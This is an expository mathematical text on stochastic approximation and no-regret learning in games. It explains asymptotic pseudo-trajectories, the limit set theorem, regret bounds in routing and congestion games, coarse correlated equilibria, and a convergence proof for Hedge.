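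Suppose a solution starts from the path's position at some late time, and let E be the largest total that the two differences in velocity accumulate over the next h units of time. If F changes by at most L times the distance between two states, the gap between the path and the solution is at most E plus L times the integral of the gap since the start. Gronwall's inequality therefore bounds the gap by E·e^{Lh}. For fixed h, this bound tends to zero as the starting time increases, because E does.

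For long stretches the bound is useless. With L = 1 and E equal to one millionth, the gap is at most 0.022 after 10 units, but after 20 units the bound is 485, far more than the distance between any two population states. The path therefore follows a solution closely for a while, then has to be compared with a new solution that starts from where the path now is. Benaïm and Hirsch call a path with this property an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory. Let Φ_s(y) be the state that the equation reaches from y after a time s. The path w is an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory if, for every h,

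the largest distance between w(t + s) and Φ_s(w(t)), over s from 0 to h, tends to zero as t grows.

### Where a pseudo-trajectory can end up

Errors that vanish in this sense can still change where the path goes in the long run. Benaïm and Hirsch discuss an example by John Ball, which in its simplest form describes a point moving round a circle. Its angle θ changes at the rate cos²θ, so the point moves in one direction and slows to a halt at the top or the bottom. If a push of 1/t is added to the rate, it contributes at most h/t over any fixed stretch h. This tends to zero, so the new path is an asymptotic pseudo-trajectory of the original equation. But the pushes add up to infinity, so the angle grows without limit and the point circles for ever. It spends longer and longer near the top and the bottom, and around time 10,000 half a turn takes about 314 units of time. The limit points of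 the path form the whole circle, even though every solution of the original equation converges to a single state.

The circle has a property that makes this possible. From the top, a tiny jump forward takes the point to a place from which the equation carries it to the bottom, and another tiny jump there leads back to the top. A set is internally chain transitive if it is closed and bounded and such a chain connects any state a in it to any state b. More exactly, for every distance ε and every time h there must be finitely many pieces of solutions with these properties:

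- each piece lasts at least h and stays in the set;
- the first starts within ε of a, and the last ends within ε of b;
- each piece after the first starts within ε of where the one before it ended.

A single stationary point is internally chain transitive, and so are a periodic orbit and any connected, closed and bounded set of stationary points. The interval from 0 to 2/3 in the two-route game is not internally chain transitive, because the replicator equation moves every state strictly between 0 and 2/3 toward 2/3. After a small jump down from 2/3, the solution moves back up, so no chain of small jumps leads back to 0. More generally, an internally chain transitive set cannot contain a smaller set that attracts everything near it, because a chain could not get away from the smaller set. The two-route game therefore has only three internally chain transitive sets, the single states 0, 2/3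 and 1.

Benaïm's limit set theorem states that the limit points of any bounded asymptotic pseudo-trajectory form an internally chain transitive set. If a and b are limit points, the path passes close to a at some late time and close to b later. We can cut the path between these times into pieces that last between h and 2h. Each piece stays close to the solution that starts at the same point, so the end of that solution is a small jump away from the start of the next. These solutions form a chain from a to b. They may run slightly outside the set of limit points, but late in the process the path is so close to this set that we can move every starting point into it without changing the solutions much.

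In the two-route game, any process that follows the replicator equation in this sense converges to 0, 2/3 or 1, because its set of limit points consists of just one of these states. Benaïm and Hirsch prove a partial converse of the theorem. Under mild conditions on the space, every connected, internally chain transitive set is the limit set of some asymptotic pseudo-trajectory. Ruling out such a set therefore requires knowing more about the errors than that their accumulated effect vanishes.

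### Why a falling function is not enough

In games with many actions, it is hard to list the internally chain transitive sets directly, and a Lyapunov function is the natural way to locate them. If V falls along every solution except at stationary points, LaSalle's principle shows that exact solutions approach the stationary points. A process with errors may not approach them, even with such a V, as a change to the example on the circle shows.

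In this example, the flow on the right half of the circle carries the point down from the top to the bottom, and every state on the left half is stationary. The height of the point is a Lyapunov function, since it strictly falls on the right and stays constant on the left. An added clockwise push of 1/t is again negligible over any fixed stretch of time, but nothing opposes it on the left half, so the point slowly climbs to the top, passes over it, and moves down the right side to the bottom. During each climb, t grows by a factor of about e^π ≈ 23, so each lap lasts about 23 times as long as the one before. The laps never end, so the height keeps rising and falling, and the limit points include the entire right half, where no state is stationary.

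The equation decreases V only away from the stationary set. The left half contains a connected path of stationary points along which V increases continuously, so tiny errors can move the process up this path unopposed. A condition on the values of V rules this out. Suppose that V is continuous, that it strictly decreases along solutions outside a set Λ and never increases along solutions starting in Λ, and that the values of V on Λ contain no interval. Then every internally chain transitive set lies inside Λ, and V is constant on it. *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, 2005) gives a short proof, which runs as follows.

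Let A be an internally chain transitive set and v the smallest value of V on A. The solution through a state of A where V = v can stay in A, so V cannot fall further along it, and this state must belong to Λ. Since the values of V on Λ contain no interval, we can choose a level c above v, as close to v as we like, that V does not take on Λ. V is strictly falling at every state of A where V = c, so solutions cross this level only downwards. Because A is closed and bounded, after a time h, V lies below c by at least some fixed amount for every solution that starts in A at or below this level. Small enough jumps cannot make up this amount, so no chain that starts below c can rise above it. Chains connect all the states of A, including one where V = v, so V is at most c on all of A. Since c can be as close to v as we like, V = v throughout A. Solutions from every state of A can therefore stay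 in A with V constant, which is possible only inside Λ, so A lies in Λ.

Every height on the left half of the circle has a stationary point, so no such level exists there. In the two-route game, V takes only the values 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at stationary points, so once the steps are small, V cannot drift upward past any level between these values.

In applications, the values of V on Λ are commonly shown to contain no interval in one of two ways. V may take only finitely many values on Λ, as in congestion games, or countably many. For potentials that are not convex, the usual tool is Sard's theorem. If V is a function of m variables with m continuous derivatives, its values at points where its gradient vanishes have total length zero, so they contain no interval.

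In population games, we can apply Sard's theorem separately to each set of actions in use, because the gradient of V need not vanish at a corner, even though the corner is stationary under the replicator equation. When everyone takes route 2, for example, V has slope −2. A stationary point is still a critical point of V among the states that use exactly the same actions. There are finitely many such sets of actions, so the values of V at stationary points form a finite union of sets of length zero, which contains no interval. Sard's theorem also requires V to be smooth enough. Costs with bounded slopes guarantee little more than one continuous derivative of V, which is too few when there are many actions, so the argument in the congestion case relies on convexity. *Chain recurrence, semiflows, and gradients* gives a three-dimensional example of a gradient flow in which some non-stationary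 states can return to themselves by chains, because the function violates conditions of this kind.

The condition on values is also as weak as it can be. Charles Conley's "fundamental theorem of dynamical systems", surveyed in Lewis (2025), *The Fundamental Theorem of Dynamical Systems*, gives every flow on a closed and bounded space a function that strictly falls outside the chain recurrent set. This set consists of the states that chains can lead back to themselves, and the function's values on it contain no interval. So a function that satisfies the condition for the set of stationary points exists exactly when every chain recurrent state is stationary. In some games every state is chain recurrent, and no Lyapunov function can then help prove convergence.

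Even where the condition holds, it guarantees convergence only to stationary points, which include the corners. It also implies that V(x_t) converges to a single value, because V is continuous and constant on the limit points. The proof for congestion games uses regret to show that this value is the minimum of V.

### How much noise the method tolerates

It remains to check when the accumulated errors vanish. For errors that shrink with the steps, this is easy. If |U_t| is at most Cγ_t for some constant C, the accumulated error over a stretch h is at most

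C Σγ_i² ≤ C h × (the largest step in the stretch),

which tends to zero as soon as the steps do. The sum of the squares over all rounds may be infinite. Errors of this kind arise when a smooth rule differs from Euler's method only to second order in the step, and Krichene and colleagues use this bound to show that Hedge follows the replicator equation.

Random errors do not shrink with the steps, so they must cancel. The standard assumption is that U_t has zero conditional mean, so it averages zero given everything that happened before it. Suppose each error is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss, and the accumulated error is the sum of the errors, each multiplied by its step size. Over one unit of clock time, 100 steps of 0.01 typically give an accumulated error of about 0.1 in size, compared with 1 if all the errors had the same sign. With 10,000 steps of 0.0001 it is typically about 0.01.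 In general, if the mean square of each error is at most σ², the mean square of the accumulated error over a stretch h is at most σ²h times the largest step.

This makes a large accumulated error unlikely on any one late stretch, but there are infinitely many stretches, so large errors could still keep occurring. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, they occur only finitely often, with probability one, if their probabilities have a finite sum. The probability that the accumulated error on a stretch exceeds a given size is at most a constant times the sum of the γ_i² over that stretch, so the probabilities for all stretches add up to at most that constant times the sum of the γ_i² over all rounds. If this last sum is finite, the errors satisfy the condition with probability one. Robbins and Monro also required square-summable steps, but for a different reason.

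Errors with fewer extreme values allow larger steps. If the averages of |U_t|^q stay bounded for some q ≥ 2, the condition holds with probability one whenever

Σγ_t^{1+q/2} is finite.

The exponent 1 + q/2 comes from a bound on the qth moment of a sum whose terms have zero conditional mean. This moment is at most a constant times the average of (Σγ_i²|U_i|²)^{q/2}, which over a stretch of length h is at most h^{q/2−1} times the average of Σγ_i^{1+q/2}|U_i|^q. For q = 2 the requirement is Σγ_t² < ∞. For steps t^{−a} it becomes a > 2/(2 + q), which means a > 1/2 with only second moments and a > 1/3 with fourth moments. Steps of 1/√t satisfy the requirement only when q > 2.

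Losses between 0 and ρ usually lead to bounded errors, which have finite moments of every order. Benaïm and colleagues note that in this case the steps are small enough if γ_t log t tends to zero. Ljung had already found that if the noise has enough finite moments, the sum of γ_t^p need be finite only for some power p. When the noise is bounded, square-summability is therefore mainly a convenience for the proof. The errors must still have zero conditional mean, because no choice of steps removes a systematic bias in what players observe.

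The theorem also requires the sequence x_t to stay bounded. This is often hard to verify when an engineer is estimating an unknown parameter, but population states satisfy it automatically because each entry is a share between 0 and 1.

### The method enters game theory

Game theorists first applied these tools to fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951 in which each player best responds to the average of what her opponents have done so far. Averages always follow a recursion with shrinking steps. If a_{t+1} is the newest observation and x_t the average of the first t, then

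x_{t+1} = x_t + (a_{t+1} − x_t)/(t + 1).

Learning slows automatically as the record grows, because each new observation counts for less in the average. In the corresponding differential equation, the average moves towards the current best response.

F is not continuous under best responses, however, because a player whose beliefs cross the point of indifference switches entirely from one action to another. Fudenberg and Kreps (1992), in *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, avoided this by adding random shocks to each player's payoffs in every round. A player who is nearly indifferent may then choose either action, and her probability of choosing each changes smoothly with her beliefs. The shocks also allow behaviour itself, not just its average, to approach a mixed equilibrium. They proved convergence for two-player games with two actions each, where the only equilibrium gives every action positive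 probability.

Yuri Kaniovski and Peyton Young, in *Learning Dynamics in Games with Stochastic Perturbations* (1995), used stochastic approximation to cover generic games with two players and two actions. Their players have incomplete information about the other side's past play and sometimes make unexplained mistakes. Play converges with probability one to a point near a stable Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, but not to the equilibrium itself, because the perturbations do not die out. Benaïm and Hirsch, in *Learning Processes, Mixed Equilibria and Dynamical Systems*, extended the result to games with several equilibria, possibly infinitely many, where a theorem about a single attracting point is not enough.

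Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin connected learning to the replicator equation itself in 1997. In their model, a player sees only the outcome of the action she took and shifts probability towards that action, by more when the outcome is better. In terms of losses, after she plays a, she moves her mixed strategy π a fraction γ(1 − ℓ_a/ρ) of the way towards always playing a. Action a gains when she plays it and loses a little whenever she plays something else. Averaged over her choice, the probability of a changes by

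γ π_a (ℓ̄ − ℓ_a)/ρ,

where ℓ̄ is her expected loss. This is one Euler step of the replicator equation, and the randomness of her choice gives an error with zero conditional mean.

When Börgers and Sarin let the step size γ tend to zero over a fixed length of time, the learning process follows the replicator equation. If γ instead stays fixed and play continues for ever, the player ends up with a single action, which need not be the best. Each time she repeats an action with a loss below ρ, she becomes more likely to repeat it again, and with positive probability she never plays another. Such a run eventually occurs. When γ is small, the equation therefore predicts her behaviour for a long time, but not as time goes to infinity. The limit set theorem can describe that limit because it uses steps that shrink during play.

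Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin returned to best responses without shocks and handled the jumps by replacing the equation with a differential inclusion, dx/dt ∈ F(x), where F(x) is a set of possible velocities. The sets must be non-empty, closed, bounded and convex, and must not grow faster than linearly in the size of x. If states x_n tend to x and velocities z_n in F(x_n) tend to z, then z must belong to F(x). Several solutions may pass through the same state, but the limit set theorem and the theorem on the values of V still hold.

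In the two-route game, suppose that every day all drivers take the route that would be faster at the average of the past states. Let x now be the share of drivers on route 1 in that average. Below 2/3 route 1 is faster, so the velocity is 1 − x, and above 2/3 it is −x. At 2/3 both routes are best responses, and F(2/3) is the interval from −2/3 to 1/3. Starting at x = 0.1, the solution reaches 2/3 after about 0.99 units of time. It stays there because zero is one of the possible velocities and the velocity on either side points back towards 2/3.

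For a congestion game with one population, V is a Lyapunov function for this inclusion, with

dV/dt = min_a ℓ_a(x) − ℓ̄(x).

This is negative except at a Nash equilibrium, so there are no unwanted stationary points at the corners. V also has the same value at all equilibria, so the condition on its values holds. Average play therefore converges to the set of equilibria. Play itself does not converge, because all the drivers take one route on any given day, and the two-route population switches back and forth forever.

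Benaïm and colleagues apply the same theory to David Blackwell's approachability theorem of 1956, which concerns a player whose outcomes are vectors. A set of vectors is approachable if she can make her average outcome converge to it, whatever the others do. Let x be any average outside the set, and let y be a point of the set nearest to x. Blackwell's condition requires the player to have a way of choosing actions that puts her expected next outcome on the far side, from x, of the plane through y at right angles to the line from x to y. The distance to the set is then a Lyapunov function that falls at least as fast as e^{−t} along solutions, and the limit set theorem implies that the average outcome in actual play also converges to the set.

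A version of Stephen Smale's treatment of the prisoner's dilemma follows from this. Suppose two suspects each serve 2 years if both stay silent and 4 if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves 5. In the repeated game, suppose one player stays silent whenever her average sentence so far is below the other player's, and confesses whenever it is above the other's by more than a small margin δ. Her average sentence then ends up no lower than the other's and at most δ above it, whatever the other does. If both players follow rules of this kind, and the probability of silence varies continuously under at least one of the rules, both averages converge to 2 years.

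Regret fits the same framework. A player's average regrets against each of her actions form a vector, and she has no regret in the long run exactly when this vector approaches the set of vectors with no positive entries.

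## What low regret alone guarantees

Hedge is one of many no-regret algorithms, and different drivers may use different ones. Some conclusions about equilibrium require only low regret, whichever algorithms the drivers use. In congestion games, low regret guarantees that the population is close to equilibrium on most days, though not every day. It guarantees much less in other games.

### Close to equilibrium on most days

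*Routing Without Regret* (Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett, 2010; first presented in 2006) studies congestion games with a continuum of players. It scales total traffic to 1 and the delay on each link to between 0 and 1. The network has m links, each route uses at most n of them, and each delay function has slope at most s. The paper assumes only that the population's average regret per day falls to ε or below after enough days. On m parallel links, Hedge needs on the order of (log m)/ε² days to reach this level. The result also covers drivers who learn only the total delay of the route they took, since they can reach it in on the order of m³/ε² days in a general network.

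Like Fudenberg and He, they measure the distance from equilibrium by the average excess delay. If it equals ε, at most a fraction √ε of the drivers could save more than √ε by switching routes. A stricter measure, such as the most any driver could save, would not work, because no-regret algorithms may occasionally send a driver down a bad route, and a driver who sees only her own delays has to try bad routes to learn about them.

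Once the average regret is at most ε, the average excess cost is at most

ε + 2√(snε) + 2m^{3/4}(sε)^{1/4}

on all but a fraction m(sε)^{1/4} of the days so far. Both quantities shrink like ε^{1/4}, while the number of days grows like 1/ε². Halving them can therefore take 2⁸ = 256 times as many days.

The proof uses the fact that a link carries the most traffic on the days when it is slowest. The average total delay on a link is therefore at least its average delay times its average traffic. The difference is the covariance between traffic and delay, which cannot be negative because delays never fall as traffic rises. A driver who picked her route at random each day, in the proportions of the average traffic, would have avoided this extra delay on average, and the best fixed route is at least as fast as such a mixture. The covariances of all the links therefore add up to at most the regret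 ε. If slopes are at most s, the variance of a link's delay is at most s times its covariance. Low regret thus keeps the delays nearly constant, and drivers who have low regret when delays are nearly constant must be close to equilibrium.

Some dependence on the slopes is unavoidable. Blum and colleagues describe two parallel links, one with no delay until it carries a third of the traffic and the other with none until it carries two thirds. Past its threshold, each link's delay rises steeply to 1. At equilibrium the traffic splits into one third and two thirds, and nobody is delayed. Learning drivers keep overloading one link and then the other, so each is jammed on about half of the days. A driver who always took the same link would also have been delayed about half the time, so regret is low. Yet at least a third of the drivers are delayed every day while the other link is free, so the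 average delay stays at least 1/3 above its equilibrium level.

The shares in this example may always be very close to their equilibrium values. But on links whose delay hardly depends on traffic, the shares can stay far from equilibrium even though nobody could save much time by switching.

If all the other drivers have low regret, no strategy would save a driver much time on more than a small fraction of days. Low regret also means that, if delays are linear in traffic, the average total delay ends up at most 4/3 of the smallest possible, whatever the slopes. Roughgarden and Tardos had proved the same ratio for equilibria.

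All these bounds measure regret against the largest possible delay, which may be far greater than the delay at equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues point out that players who want their regret to be a small fraction of the equilibrium delay must reduce their steps to match the worst delay the network could produce. If the worst delay is ten times the equilibrium delay, they need about a hundred times as many days.

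### The proof for a convex potential

A shorter argument uses the potential V, and Krichene and colleagues note that it works for any game whose potential is convex. Take one population of size 1 and an equilibrium x*, and write V* for V(x*), the minimum of V. A convex function lies above its tangents, and the slopes of V are the losses, so

V(x_t) − V* ≤ Σ_a ℓ_a(x_t)(x_{t,a} − x*_a).

The right-hand side is the population's average loss in round t minus the expected loss of a player who draws her action with the probabilities x*. Now multiply by γ_t and add up the rounds. The accumulated loss of a player who always draws from x* is a weighted average of the accumulated losses of the fixed actions, so it is at least as large as that of the best one. Hence

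Σ_{t≤T} γ_t (V(x_t) − V*) ≤ R_T,

where R_T is the population's regret, the average of the players' individual regrets. With several populations, R_T is the sum of their regrets weighted by size. The players may all use different algorithms, because R_T/Σγ_t tends to zero or below if the same holds for each player. Since the left-hand side is never negative, the population's regret cannot be negative either.

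Dividing by Σγ_t shows that the weighted average of V(x_t) tends to V*. By convexity, V at the averaged state is at most this average, so it also tends to V*. The averaged state therefore approaches the set of equilibria. For any δ > 0, the states at distance δ or more from this set form a closed and bounded region, where the minimum of V is strictly above V*. Once V at the averaged state falls below that minimum, the averaged state is within δ of an equilibrium.

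The same inequality shows that V(x_t) is close to V* on most rounds, when round t has weight γ_t. Rounds with V(x_t) ≥ V* + c add at least c times their weight to the sum, so they make up at most a fraction R_T/(cΣγ_t) of the total weight, which tends to zero for every c > 0.

We can also find a single set of rounds along which play converges and whose share of the weight tends to 1. For each positive integer k, we call a round k-bad if V(x_t) ≥ V* + 1/k. We choose times T_1 < T_2 < … such that from T_k onwards the k-bad rounds never make up more than 1/k of the weight so far, and we discard the k-bad rounds between T_k and T_{k+1}. A k-bad round is also bad for every larger k, so at any time between T_k and T_{k+1}, all the rounds discarded so far are k-bad and make up at most 1/k of the weight. On the remaining rounds, V(x_t) tends to V* and the state approaches the equilibria.

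In the two-route game, V(x) − V* = (3/2)(x − 2/3)². On a day when the share on route 1 misses 2/3 by 0.1 or more, V is therefore at least 0.015 above its minimum. If the average regret is 0.0015, such days make up at most a tenth of the weight. Krichene and colleagues show that, whatever losses it meets, Hedge has a discounted regret of at most

ρ log(1/π_min) + (ρ/8) Σγ_t²,

where π_min is the smallest starting probability. With steps of 1/√t and an even start, this bound brings the average regret down to 0.0015 after about three million days. In fact, Hedge stays within 0.1 of equilibrium from the third day on. The general bound is weak because it also has to cover algorithms that do far worse.

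The potential argument also improves the result of Blum and colleagues. Let g be the average excess cost. Moving a fraction λ of all drivers, chosen evenly from every route, to the fastest routes available to them lowers V by at least λg − λ²sn. If V starts within v of its minimum, it can fall by at most v, so taking λ = g/(2sn) gives g ≤ 2√(snv), provided v is at most sn. V exceeds its minimum by more than ε^{2/3} on at most a fraction ε^{1/3} of the days. On all the other days, the average excess cost is at most 2√(sn)·ε^{1/3}. This bound no longer depends on the number of links, and halving the bound takes 64 times as many days instead of 256.

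These results do not require small steps or the replicator equation. Averages also converge in monotone games, which may have no potential. *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) shows that the time average of Hedge can converge to equilibrium even with a fixed step so large that regret does not vanish.

### Jams that never stop

An actual no-regret algorithm can produce jams that recur forever, like those on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in the earlier example. Suppose all drivers in the two-route game follow Hedge with steps of 1/√t, except that on those days everyone takes route 1. After each such day they return to Hedge, which includes that day's losses in its updates.

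Hedge's own regret is at most the bound above, which grows like (log T)/4 in this game. Each special day adds at most ργ_t. The steps on the special days add up to 1 + 0.71 + 0.5 + … ≈ 3.4, so with ρ = 2 the special days add less than 7 in total. The total weight grows like 2√T, so the average regret tends to zero. This holds for any losses, so the altered rule is a no-regret algorithm. But the share on route 1 returns to 1 on every special day, so play never converges.

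This example requires the drivers to have the same special days. If each driver chose her own at random and independently, the exceptions would average out over the population, and the state would hardly move. But the definition of regret allows this kind of coordination, so to prove that play itself converges, we need to know more about the players' learning rule than its regret.

### Negative regret without equilibrium

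If the potential is not convex, even the averaged state may fail to approach an equilibrium. Suppose a population chooses between two messaging services, A and B, each of which becomes more useful as more people join it. Let x now be the share of people who use A, and let the losses be 2 − 2x for A and 1 + x for B. The three equilibria are everyone on B (x = 0), everyone on A (x = 1), and a mixture at x = 1/3, where both services have a loss of 4/3.

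Now let the whole population use A on odd days and B on even days.

| | Loss when all use A | Loss when all use B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving with the crowd | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Every player has a regret of −0.5 a day, so their average daily loss is at least 0.5 lower than it would be with any fixed action. The averaged state tends to 1/2, where A has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 1.5. This is not an equilibrium, because players using B would do better by switching to A.

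The first inequality of the proof fails here because the game's potential, V(x) = x − 3x²/2, is concave and so lies below its tangents. From x = 0 to x = 1, the tangent at 0 rises by 1, while V falls by 1/2.

Players can alternate like this even when each uses an algorithm that guarantees no regret against any losses. Each player follows the alternating schedule as long as her accumulated regret is not positive, and switches permanently to Hedge if it ever becomes positive. Her regret at the switch is at most one day's loss, and Hedge keeps further regret small, so the guarantee holds. When everyone uses this algorithm, nobody's regret ever becomes positive, and the alternation goes on forever.

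Low swap regret, a stricter condition, does not guarantee convergence either. Swap regret compares a player's losses with what she would have lost if she had replaced one action by another every time she used it. On the days when she used A, she would have lost 2 instead of 0 with B, and on the days when she used B, she would have lost 2 instead of 1 with A. She has no swap regret because the population is at an equilibrium every day, but it keeps switching between equilibria.

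### Coarse correlated equilibria in finite games

In games with finitely many players and actions, low regret leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium. Let p be a probability distribution over the possible combinations of everyone's actions, and write a for such a combination and a_{−i} for the actions of everyone except player i. The distribution p is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every action k,

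E_p[ℓ_i(a)] ≤ E_p[ℓ_i(k, a_{−i})].

We can picture a mediator who draws a combination of actions from p and tells each player her action. Before the draw, each player must either agree to follow the mediator or commit to a fixed action. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by committing. A correlated equilibrium is stricter because it also requires that nobody gains by switching after she hears her action. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' actions are independent.

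If p is the frequency of each combination in the first T rounds, the difference between the two sides of the inequality is player i's average regret against action k. When all players have vanishing regret, every limit point of these frequencies is a coarse correlated equilibrium. When all players have vanishing swap regret, every limit point is a correlated equilibrium. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, traces coarse correlated equilibrium to Moulin and Vial in 1978 and no-regret algorithms to Hannan in 1957.

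The set of coarse correlated equilibria can be very large. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give a two-player game in which it includes play that uses only strictly dominated actions, meaning actions for which some other action is better whatever the opponent does. In terms of losses, each player loses 0 if both choose A or both choose B, and 1 otherwise. Each action also has an inferior copy, A⁻ or B⁻, which counts as the original for matching but always adds 0.2 to its user's loss. Suppose that the players choose A⁻ together half of the time and B⁻ together the other half. Each loses 0.2 per round, whereas a player who always chose A would have matched only half of the time and lost 0.5 per round on average. Neither player therefore has any regret. The same holds for any added loss up to 0.5. Both players do have swap regret, since replacing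 A⁻ by A would lower the loss by 0.2 each time.

Their other example is a game in which both players always have the same loss:

| | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Play B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Play C | 6 | 3 | 4 |

B is always better than C, and once nobody plays C, A is always better than B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to play A. But if the players cycle through A, B and C together, they lose 2 on average. Always playing B would also lose 2, and always playing A would lose 7/3, so no fixed action would have done better. Regret can therefore be exactly zero far from equilibrium, even in a game with a potential (the common loss) and only one equilibrium.

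Viossat and Zapechelnyuk also show that many common algorithms avoid these outcomes. In two-player games, if each player uses only actions that she regrets not having played more, dominated actions die out. If the game is also a potential game, each player's average play approaches the set of Nash equilibria. In two-player zero-sum games, the average play of any two no-regret players approaches equilibrium even without this restriction.

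Piliouras and colleagues contrast finite games, where no-regret play may use dominated actions, with routing in a continuum, where average traffic approaches equilibrium. The difference comes from the convex potential of routing games, not from the number of players. Suppose a very large population meets at random in pairs to play the matching game, and everyone uses A⁻ on odd days and B⁻ on even days. Each player loses 0.2 a day, while always choosing A would lose 0.5, so the whole population can use dominated actions forever without regret.

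## Hedge in congestion games: the full convergence proof of 2014–15

A learning rule with low regret can still produce traffic jams that recur forever, and one that only follows the replicator equation can stop where an unused route would be faster. Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2014), in *On the convergence of no-regret learning in selfish routing*, proved that play itself converges to the set of Nash equilibria when the learning rule has no regret and also approximates the replicator equation, as Hedge does. That paper treated routing games, and the journal article, *Online Learning of Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2015), covers congestion games in general.

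The theorem covers any congestion game whose cost functions are nondecreasing and have bounded slopes. The members of each population start with the same probabilities, all positive, and everyone applies Hedge after each round with steps γ_t that decrease to zero and have an infinite sum. Under these conditions, the distance from the state x_t to the set of Nash equilibria tends to zero.

### What the players see and share

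As before, players see the losses of all actions available to their population but need not know the load on any single link. Krichene and colleagues leave the case where each player sees only her own loss as an extension.

The common start matters because the shares are the average of the players' probabilities, and an average of Hedge learners with different probabilities does not generally behave like a Hedge learner. If half of the drivers in the two-route game start out certain to take route 1 and the other half certain to take route 2, the state is x = 1/2 and never changes, because Hedge leaves a probability of zero at zero. If every driver instead starts with a probability of 1/2 for each route, the state is also x = 1/2, but more of them take route 1 the next day.

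Different populations may start from different probabilities, but all players must use the same sequence of step sizes. Krichene and colleagues end by asking whether players with different step sizes would also converge.

### Hedge as an approximate replicator rule

Let π_t be a player's strategy in round t, and let ℓ̄ = Σ_b π_{t,b} ℓ_b be her expected loss. One step of Hedge is

π_{t+1,a} = π_{t,a} exp(−γ_t ℓ_a/ρ) / Σ_b π_{t,b} exp(−γ_t ℓ_b/ρ).

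When γ_t is small, the exponential in the numerator is close to 1 − γ_t ℓ_a/ρ, and the sum in the denominator is close to 1 − γ_t ℓ̄/ρ. Their ratio is close to 1 + γ_t(ℓ̄ − ℓ_a)/ρ, so

π_{t+1,a} − π_{t,a} ≈ γ_t π_{t,a} (ℓ̄ − ℓ_a)/ρ.

If we measure time as the sum of the step sizes, round t lasts γ_t. Dividing the change in strategy during that round by γ_t and letting γ_t tend to zero gives the replicator equation.

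A proof needs a bound on what this approximation leaves out. It helps to define a "soft" average of the losses,

ℓ̃_t = −(ρ/γ_t) log Σ_b π_{t,b} exp(−γ_t ℓ_b/ρ).

With this definition the Hedge step takes an exact and simple form:

π_{t+1,a} = π_{t,a} exp(γ_t (ℓ̃_t − ℓ_a)/ρ).

The soft average lies between the smallest and largest loss and gives slightly more weight to small losses than ℓ̄ does. By the concavity of the logarithm, it never exceeds ℓ̄.

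Hoeffding's lemma bounds the gap between the two averages. If a random variable X takes values in an interval of length c, then for every number s the logarithm of the mean of e^{sX} is at most s times the mean of X plus s²c²/8. To see why, differentiate the logarithm twice with respect to s. The result is the variance of X under reweighted probabilities, and a variable in an interval of length c has a variance of at most c²/4. Integrating twice gives the bound. Here X is the loss ℓ_b/ρ of an action drawn from π_t, so c = 1, and s = −γ_t. The lemma then gives

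0 ≤ ℓ̄ − ℓ̃_t ≤ ργ_t/8.

The error U_{t,a} is the actual change in π_a divided by γ_t, minus the rate π_{t,a}(ℓ̄ − ℓ_a)/ρ in the replicator equation. Replacing ℓ̄ by ℓ̃_t contributes between −γ_tπ_{t,a}/8 and 0. If γ_t ≤ 1, replacing e^z by 1 + z contributes between 0 and 0.72γ_tπ_{t,a}, because 0 ≤ e^z − 1 − z ≤ 0.72z² for |z| ≤ 1. The total error therefore lies between −0.125γ_tπ_{t,a} and 0.72γ_tπ_{t,a}.

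For the two routes with losses x and 2(1 − x), these are the first three rounds from x = 0.1 with steps of 1/t:

| Round | Step | Share on route 1 | Replicator rate | Change under Hedge, divided by the step | Error | Next share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.0765 | 0.1063 | 0.0298 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.206 | 0.1131 | 0.1245 | 0.0114 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.269 | 0.1173 | 0.1225 | 0.0052 | 0.309 |

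The first step is too large for Hedge to follow the replicator equation closely, but by the third round Hedge moves only 4% faster. The early errors all push the share up, so Hedge passes 0.6 after about 330 rounds, compared with about 410 for the equation. With steps of 1/√t, Hedge passes 0.6 after 14 rounds.

Krichene and colleagues prove convergence for a wider class. They call a learning rule an approximate replicator rule, or AREP, if its updates have the form

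π_{t+1,a} − π_{t,a} = γ_t (π_{t,a}(ℓ̄ − ℓ_a)/ρ + U_{t,a}),

where the errors are bounded, possibly random, and their accumulated effect vanishes over any fixed stretch of the clock. Hedge belongs to the class because its errors are of order γ_t, and the accumulated effect of such errors vanishes as the steps do.

The simplest member of the class has no errors at all. It is Euler's method for the replicator equation, and Krichene and colleagues call it REP:

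π_{t+1,a} = π_{t,a} (1 + γ_t(ℓ̄ − ℓ_a)/ρ).

The new values sum to 1, and none is negative if γ_t is at most 1. REP comes from the same trade-off as Hedge, but with the penalty ½Σ_a π_{t,a}(π_a/π_{t,a} − 1)² instead of the relative entropy.

### The regret bound

The exact form of the Hedge step also leads to the regret bound. Taking logarithms gives

log(π_{t+1,a}/π_{t,a}) = γ_t (ℓ̃_t − ℓ_a(x_t))/ρ.

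Adding this up over T rounds makes the intermediate probabilities cancel:

Σ_{t≤T} γ_t (ℓ̃_t − ℓ_a(x_t)) = ρ log(π_{T+1,a}/π_{1,a}) ≤ −ρ log π_min,

where π_min is the smallest starting probability. The inequality holds because no probability exceeds 1. If the player's expected loss in round t were ℓ̃_t, the left-hand side would be her discounted regret against action a. Her actual expected loss is larger by at most ργ_t/8, and this difference has weight γ_t in the regret. Hence

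R_T ≤ −ρ log π_min + (ρ/8) Σ_{t≤T} γ_t².

The bound holds for any sequence of losses between 0 and ρ, because the argument doesn't depend on where the losses come from. The first term comes from starting with little probability on the best action. It grows logarithmically in the inverse of that probability, so a starting probability of one in a million contributes 13.8ρ. The second term comes from reacting to each round's losses.

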